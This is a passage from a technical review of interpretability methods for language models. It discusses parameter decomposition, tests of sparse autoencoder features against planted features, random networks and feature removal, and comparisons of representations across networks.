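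In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece adds one direction to the output, in proportion to the incoming activation's component along another direction. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. They trained the decomposition so that the model's output stays nearly the same when the other pieces are wholly or partly removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

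The requirement that unused pieces be harmless even when some of them are switched on rules out the equivalent of a dictionary with one entry per text. Without this requirement, a researcher could invent a separate piece for each input and have it produce exactly the right output. Each input would need only one piece, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. To see whether the count depended on the number available, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the fit with half, twice and four times as many pieces. In all these fits, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens, a lower count than 9,972 because the threshold is different. They also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from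 its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

This is better evidence for a definite count than any of the SAE results above, because the extra capacity stayed unused while sparsity and accuracy remained about the same. The count still depends on the method's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if the penalty on frequently used pieces is too weak, the method finds fewer pieces, each with several unrelated roles.

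They motivate that penalty with an argument similar to the one behind the half-log-n rule. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a piece that matters N times needs ½ log₂ N bits, plus a constant, for each of its numbers. The penalty they use, however, grows roughly as N log₂ N. Splitting a piece that matters 1,000 times into two that matter 500 times each therefore lowers the penalty by about 1,000 bits, or one bit for each time the piece matters.

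A single operation may need pieces from several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group the pieces into larger components. For k groups, they minimise

sum over groups of (times used) × (log₂ k + α × number of pieces)

The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name a group, and α sets the description length added for inspecting each piece in it. With about 10,000 groups and α at 1, merging two single pieces that matter equally often lowers the total description length when each matters in more than about 13% of the cases where the other does. With α at 10, the threshold is 60%. The number of components therefore depends on α, much as the number of features depends on the error tolerance. The researchers did not tune α carefully, because most pieces were already interpretable on their own.

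The decomposition is also only partly faithful to the network. With just the pieces that matter for each token, the model predicted about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant pieces could change the output drastically if a search had enough steps to find the worst combination.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that interpretability requires a short description, but that researchers have not agreed on what to describe. An SAE shortens the description of activations, and their own method shortens the description of the weights used on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including the nonlinear steps between the weights. Two sets of weights that take the same number of bits to describe could perform computations of very different complexity, and the group knows of no general way to measure how simple a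 computation is.

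## Testing stable features against known answers, random networks and interventions

An SAE can learn the same wrong feature in every training run, and that feature can still have a short description, as the earlier example of a low L0 showed. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives another example with five artificial features, one of them correlated with the other four. When L0 was 1.8 instead of the correct 2.0, the learned versions of those four each contained some of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. When the correlation was zero, they contained none of it. The data determined the direction of the error, so a new seed would probably repeat it.

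Researchers can't detect this kind of error by checking whether runs agree, so they plant known features in artificial data, repeat the analysis on networks with random weights, remove features to see what changes, and look for the same structure in other networks.

### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, score SAEs trained on planted features in three ways:

- **Direction.** They pair learned and planted features one-to-one and average the cosines.
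- **Uniqueness.** They find the closest planted feature for each learned one. If 100 learned features have only 60 different closest matches, the score is 0.6.
- **Detection.** They treat each learned feature as a detector of its closest planted feature. The F1 score combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the planted feature's occurrences that it catches.

The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, to mimic real networks, which probably have more features than any SAE can hold.

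Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose dictionary entries one at a time to explain what the earlier entries left unexplained, explained the most variance in the data but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own, had the best F1 score, about 0.88, despite explaining less variance. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations held information that no SAE recovered.

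In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs the correct settings and still found poor recovery. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and set the dictionary size to 3,200 and L0 to 20, the true values. With equally common features, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three planted features had a learned match with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

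It is unclear how far such rankings carry over to real networks. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in choosing the largest coefficients across a batch of activations instead of within each activation. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two types were almost equally stable and explained almost the same amount of variance.

The ranking can also change between artificial data sets. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted equally common features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active at a time. With 9,216 features, the average cosine between planted and learned directions was 0.78 for ReLU SAEs and 0.23 for TopK. With 12,288 features, TopK scored 0.18, little better than the score of about 0.14 expected from random directions.

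### Does agreement track recovery?

Choi and colleagues tested 16 settings that varied the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the coefficients. Song and colleagues also found that agreement between runs converged to recovery in the much smaller artificial test described earlier.

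These correlations compare whole dictionaries, and easy data raise both scores, so they do not show that a dictionary's recurring features are the true ones. Choi and colleagues say that agreement does not establish recovery.

Low agreement between runs is more conclusive than high agreement, because two identical features can both be wrong. If two learned features each have a cosine of c with the same true feature, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.95 this is 0.805, so if features from two runs have a cosine below 0.805, at least one of them has a cosine below 0.95 with the true feature.

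Duplicate features can also raise a dictionary's agreement score. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a separate search for the best coefficients for each activation, and added a penalty on similar features that are active together. On CLIP, an image model, the version without the penalty had higher agreement between seeds than the full version, 0.85 compared with 0.78. But 5,564 of its 12,288 features were duplicates, compared with one in the full version, and its agreement fell when the researchers removed them.

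The full method recovered planted features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while its average agreement on four real networks was 0.84. Real activations may contain more features than the artificial data, or may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Passing a test with planted features therefore shows only that a method works when activations are such sums. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find features under ideal conditions is unlikely to find them in a language model.

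Planted data can also be used to check benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" that has the planted directions and coefficients. A benchmark that doesn't score the oracle above the damaged SAEs is not measuring recovery of the planted features.

### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. One version used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As a control, they also fed the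 trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the random-vector control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models.

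Random networks can produce explainable features because the text already has structure. A word enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers usually keep the vectors for different words distinct. An SAE can then learn a feature for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days.

Heap and colleagues could still distinguish trained networks from randomised ones by measuring how many different tokens each feature responds to. They used the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 4 bits for one equally active on 16. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features stayed close to detecting single words.

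Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability measurements on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, although many features still received high explanation scores. Stability may have collapsed because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but the dictionary had only 16,384 entries, so each run could group the tokens differently. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not, at least for the dictionary as a whole. Individual word features may still recur in a random network.

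If a feature is absent from random networks, training probably created it, but the trained network may not use it. The choice of random network also matters. On several measures, Heap and colleagues' networks with rescaled random weights were closer to the trained model than the network at initialization was.

### SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B in three forms. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, and a *frozen encoder* keeps its random starting weights. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

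| Test and SAE type | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of explanations, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Classifying texts with one feature, BatchTopK | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing, BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test replaces the feature coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.57–0.62 is only a small improvement, though the soft-frozen result is more convincing.

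However, a soft-frozen dictionary is far from random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given target. Moving that direction as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to about 0.67. The benchmark results may therefore mean that a feature can do well while pointing only roughly the right way, rather than that training is unnecessary. The frozen-decoder version isn't wholly random either, because its encoder still learns when each entry should be active.

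Matching entries between seeds would probably catch what these benchmarks miss. Suppose two soft-frozen runs each turned an entry towards the same target, reaching a cosine of about 0.67 with it. If the entries' remaining components were unrelated, the cosine between the entries would be about 0.67², or 0.45, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. The runs must start from different directions, though, because a shared start inflates agreement.

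### Removing stable and unstable features

Explanations and classification scores show what a feature correlates with. To find out how much it contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features from one of their GPT-2 SAEs. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Draw N stable features at random and, separately, 4N unstable ones.
2. Set the coefficients of one group to zero on held-out text and rebuild the activations from the remaining features.
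3. Measure how much variance the reconstruction still explains.
4. Put the reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, and measure the change in next-token loss, which is higher when the model predicts worse.
5. Repeat with ten random draws for each N, and do the same for the other group.

They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. But stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often, so this removes about 64% more activations from the unstable group. That should make unstable features look more important than they would if the same number of activations were removed from each group.

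Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised next-token loss only modestly. Removing a much smaller number of stable features clearly worsened both measures more. In another version, the researchers rescaled each reconstruction to its original length to separate the effect of losing particular directions from the effect of shortening the vector.

The test matches stable and unstable features on how often they are active but not on how strongly. More of the stable features have very large coefficients, and removing a large coefficient loses more of the activation. The result therefore shows that stable features carry more of the signal, but it doesn't show that a stable feature matters more than an unstable one of equal strength.

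### What the two kinds respond to

Stable and unstable features both include some with low token entropy and some with high. The unstable features respond to text ranging from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments. The stable ones respond to text ranging from single words and close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express.

Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as the others to have a perfect explanation score. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only the explanations, on a test with 50 features of each kind.

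Unstable features are also active less often, and rarely active features may be more likely to respond to a narrow string of letters. Comparing stable and unstable features that are active equally often would show how much of the difference remains.

### Do several unstable features share one job?

Removing only a few members of a group can understate the group's effect. Suppose ten features point in the same direction and each supplies a tenth of a signal. Removing one loses 1% of the signal's squared length, while removing all ten loses 100%. Randomly removing a quarter of all unstable features would lose about 8% on average.

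The most informative result is therefore the one with nearly all the unstable features removed. About 10% of the 16,384 features were unstable, so 4N covers the whole group when N is about 400. If the damage is still small then, redundancy among the unstable features can't explain it. Based on average firing rates, only about three of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable, while about 38 are stable.

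The pooling experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. A dictionary of the least reproducible pooled features explained less variance than an SAE given the same short training from random weights.

But features that are unimportant on average can still matter in particular cases. In the massive-activation study described earlier, most of the important GPT-2 features did not recur. Stable and unstable features could also carry the same information, in which case removing only one kind would understate its role.

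A more direct test would remove the unstable features' whole shared subspace from the activation itself. The effect should be compared with that of removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and the same variance, since removing enough of any activation harms prediction.

### Recurrence in other networks

All these tests concern SAEs trained on one network. Structure that also appears in independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network's weights. Different networks have different coordinates, so researchers usually compare how each network arranges the same inputs.

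Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested the idea that networks come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their captions, using two main kinds of measure:

- **Global similarity.** Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among all the inputs at once.
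- **Shared neighbours.** For each input, the researchers found the ten nearest inputs in each network and measured how many the two lists had in common.

Global similarity measures such as linear CKA can be high even for unrelated networks. For two independent isotropic Gaussian clouds with n points in d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 points, it is about 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 in 8,192. Width has much less effect on the overlap between nearest-neighbour sets. The expected overlap by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

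To correct for chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and recalculated the score s. They took the value τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and calculated

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. Studies often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they offer more chances. Gröger and colleagues therefore applied each shuffle to every layer and took the best match again, so τ allowed for the search.

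Linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards, when global similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly placed the same inputs close together, but not at increasingly similar distances.

Later work narrows this finding. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement weakens when neighbours must also have similar distances or cosines in both networks, with only about 5% left at one strict setting. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites evidence that the overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but is stable if that number grows in proportion to the set. A fixed number tests a finer distinction as the set grows, since ten neighbours are the nearest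 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million.

Shared neighbourhoods are not the same as shared features. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary recur more often. They see a resemblance between this finding and the result on shared neighbourhoods, but call it an analogy because the neighbourhood result concerns inputs and theirs concerns dictionary entries.

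A researcher could test features directly by training an SAE on each network and correlating the features' activations on the same texts. The correction for chance should shuffle whole documents, because the method of Gröger and colleagues assumes that inputs are interchangeable, and tokens from one document are not. It should also repeat the search for the best match after every shuffle. Very rare features need separate treatment, because two features that are each active on only one token will correlate perfectly if they share that token.

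A feature that passes may still reflect the text rather than anything the networks learned. For example, two untrained networks can both separate "Tuesday" from other words. A pair of random networks is therefore a better baseline than shuffled documents alone for testing whether the networks learned the feature.

### Reading mixed results

Suppose a feature for the word "Tuesday" recurs in every seed, and an SAE fitted to an untrained copy of the network has a feature active on the same tokens. Its recurrence means the fitting procedure finds the feature reliably, but the match in the untrained network shows that the text and the architecture are enough to produce it, so it is not evidence that the network has learned about days.

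A trained network may still use a feature that was present before training. To test this, a researcher could remove the feature wherever it is active, separately remove an equally long component in a random direction on the same tokens, and compare the changes in next-token loss. If removing the feature raises the loss more, the network relies on information that was present before training. If not, the feature may just be a trace of the input word, or another feature may carry the same information.

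The trained feature might respond to both "Tuesday" and "the day after Monday", while the untrained one responds only to "Tuesday". Testing both only on the word "Tuesday" would hide this difference, so the researcher should include texts that express the idea in other words.

Other combinations call for different follow-up tests:

| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs across seeds, absent from random networks, little effect when removed | The network ignores it, or other features carry the same information | Remove related features together |
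| Does not recur, large effect when removed | Each run covers an important direction or subspace differently | Compare subspaces instead of single features |
| Recurs across seeds, no match in another trained network | The feature is specific to one network, or the other SAE divides it among several features | Train a classifier to detect it from the other network's activations |
| Recurs across seeds, but the method fails on similar planted data | The method makes a systematic error | Change L0 and the dictionary size, then check whether the direction moves |
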